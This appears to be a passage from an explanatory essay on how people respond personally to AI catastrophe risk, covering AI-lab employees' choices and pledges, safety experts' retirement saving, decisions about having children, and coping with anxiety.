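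Other employees spoke up without resigning, by signing a statement that asked the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). Whether an employee should stay depends on what she does and who would replace her. If she makes models more capable, leaving might slow the work slightly, but if she tests them for dangerous behaviour and her replacement would be less willing to report a failure, leaving could make things worse. She should decide in advance what she would refuse to do, because each small compromise may look reasonable by itself.

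A person outside the industry can promise not to join it. Harding has pledged not to seek work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet, xAI or Meta for at least five years from January 2026. He admits this seems "a bit silly" because he isn't well known and hasn't seen anyone else do it, but he hopes it will help a little if others follow. A pledge like this hurts a company only if it wanted to hire the person.

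*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes coordinating a work stoppage through a conditional pledge for researchers already at the leading AI companies. If the pledge took effect only once half the researchers at every leading company had signed, nobody would have to sacrifice her career alone, and no company would lose its staff while its rivals kept theirs. The first step would be to survey researchers about which version of the pledge, if any, they would sign. The condition might never be met, but a survey would take little effort and would show how much support there is.

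Pledges could also change what researchers consider acceptable. Ord points out that laboratories don't clone people, mainly because most researchers don't want to rather than because of inspections. A similar norm would be harder to establish for AI, since companies pay researchers very well to build it and many of these researchers believe they are helping humanity.

### Saving, children and mental health

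Business Insider asked six AI safety experts how they manage their money. The table is based on Mint's *If AI could end humanity, why save for retirement?*. A detail about David Krueger comes from *Σύνταξη ή Αποκάλυψη;* (2026), a report on the same interviews in the Greek newspaper Ημέρα.

| Expert | Chance of extinction or catastrophe from AI | Retirement saving |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.9% over the next century, unless humanity changes course | Continues |
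| Zvi Mowshowitz | About 70% in his lifetime | Continues |
| Nate Soares | Over 50% within ten years | Has stopped |
| David Krueger | Over 50%, perhaps within five years | Spends no time planning for it |
| Adam Gleave | 15% over several decades | Saves more |
| Andreas Kirsch | Thinks extinction possible | Hasn't changed his plans |

Yampolskiy saves because he sees a 0.1 per cent chance of survival and would rather not be poor if he survives. That is a weak reason by itself, but he is right to save, mainly because the danger may come after he retires. In a simple model with logarithmic utility and no interest, a person should plan to spend in retirement in proportion to her chance of reaching it. If that chance were 0.1 per cent, she would set aside about a thousandth of her money. But Yampolskiy's estimate covers a century. If the risk is constant, he has a 25 per cent chance of surviving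 the next twenty years, and under the same model he should set aside a fifth.

Soares stopped paying into his retirement account about ten years ago, although he still has the money he put in before. Stopping is harder to reverse than saving, because a saver who becomes convinced that the end is near can still spend the money, while ten years of missed saving are hard to make up.

The same point counts against giving up retirement saving out of optimism about AI. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that Elon Musk considers such saving pointless because AI and robots will end scarcity. The economist Olivia Mitchell calls this advice risky in the Pension Research Council's *Why Optimism Isn’t a Retirement Strategy* (2026). If Musk is right, people who saved will have given up some earlier spending. If AI brings neither abundance nor extinction, those who followed his advice will be poor in old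 age.

AI could also make saving more important. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) argues that if AI does the work people do now, those with more capital will benefit at the expense of others. Gleave saves more because he fears that AI will eliminate jobs. Ημέρα reports that he keeps about half his portfolio in broad share indexes and has also invested heavily in companies that supply chips and data centres for AI. These investments protect him if AI takes his job, but they give him a financial reason to want AI development to continue. Yampolskiy avoids investing directly in the laboratories that build advanced AI.

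Six experts can't show how most people behave. In *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers’ Expectations*, Chapleau, Cooper and Hagler (2026) used American surveys from December 2024 and December 2025. Workers who feared losing their jobs to AI were about 8 percentage points more likely than others to expect to save a smaller share of their income, after allowing for differences such as income and age. Some may already have been short of money. The surveys asked about expected saving and unemployment, not actual saving or extinction, so they don't show that fear of catastrophe has changed what ordinary people do.

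Telling people that AI will arrive soon may not change much either. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes an experiment from March 2024 in which some participants read that AI would threaten jobs by 2026 and others by 2030 or 2060. Those who read the earlier dates were not significantly more alarmed.

Krueger has also chosen not to have children, and he gave up large salaries at technology companies to work on AI's dangers. Others who expect catastrophe have become parents, hoping to give their child a good childhood even if they can't promise a long life. The probability of extinction doesn't settle this choice, because people also disagree about whether a short, happy life is worth starting. Waiting two years to learn more may make little difference to a 28-year-old woman, but a 41-year-old may lose her chance of having a child. Anyone who wants children but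 decides against having them because of a forecast has reason to be cautious, since forecasts changed so much within a single year.

Fear of extinction can harm people long before any catastrophe. People who have lived with it recommend ordinary habits, such as sleeping enough, seeing friends and keeping some time for work and hobbies unrelated to AI. Someone who can't think about anything else may have an anxiety disorder as well as a reasonable fear, and treatment can help with the disorder even if the danger is real. Depression also makes people's forecasts gloomier, so a depressed person who is about to resign or empty her savings because of AI should wait, if she can, until she has recovered enough to look at the evidence again.
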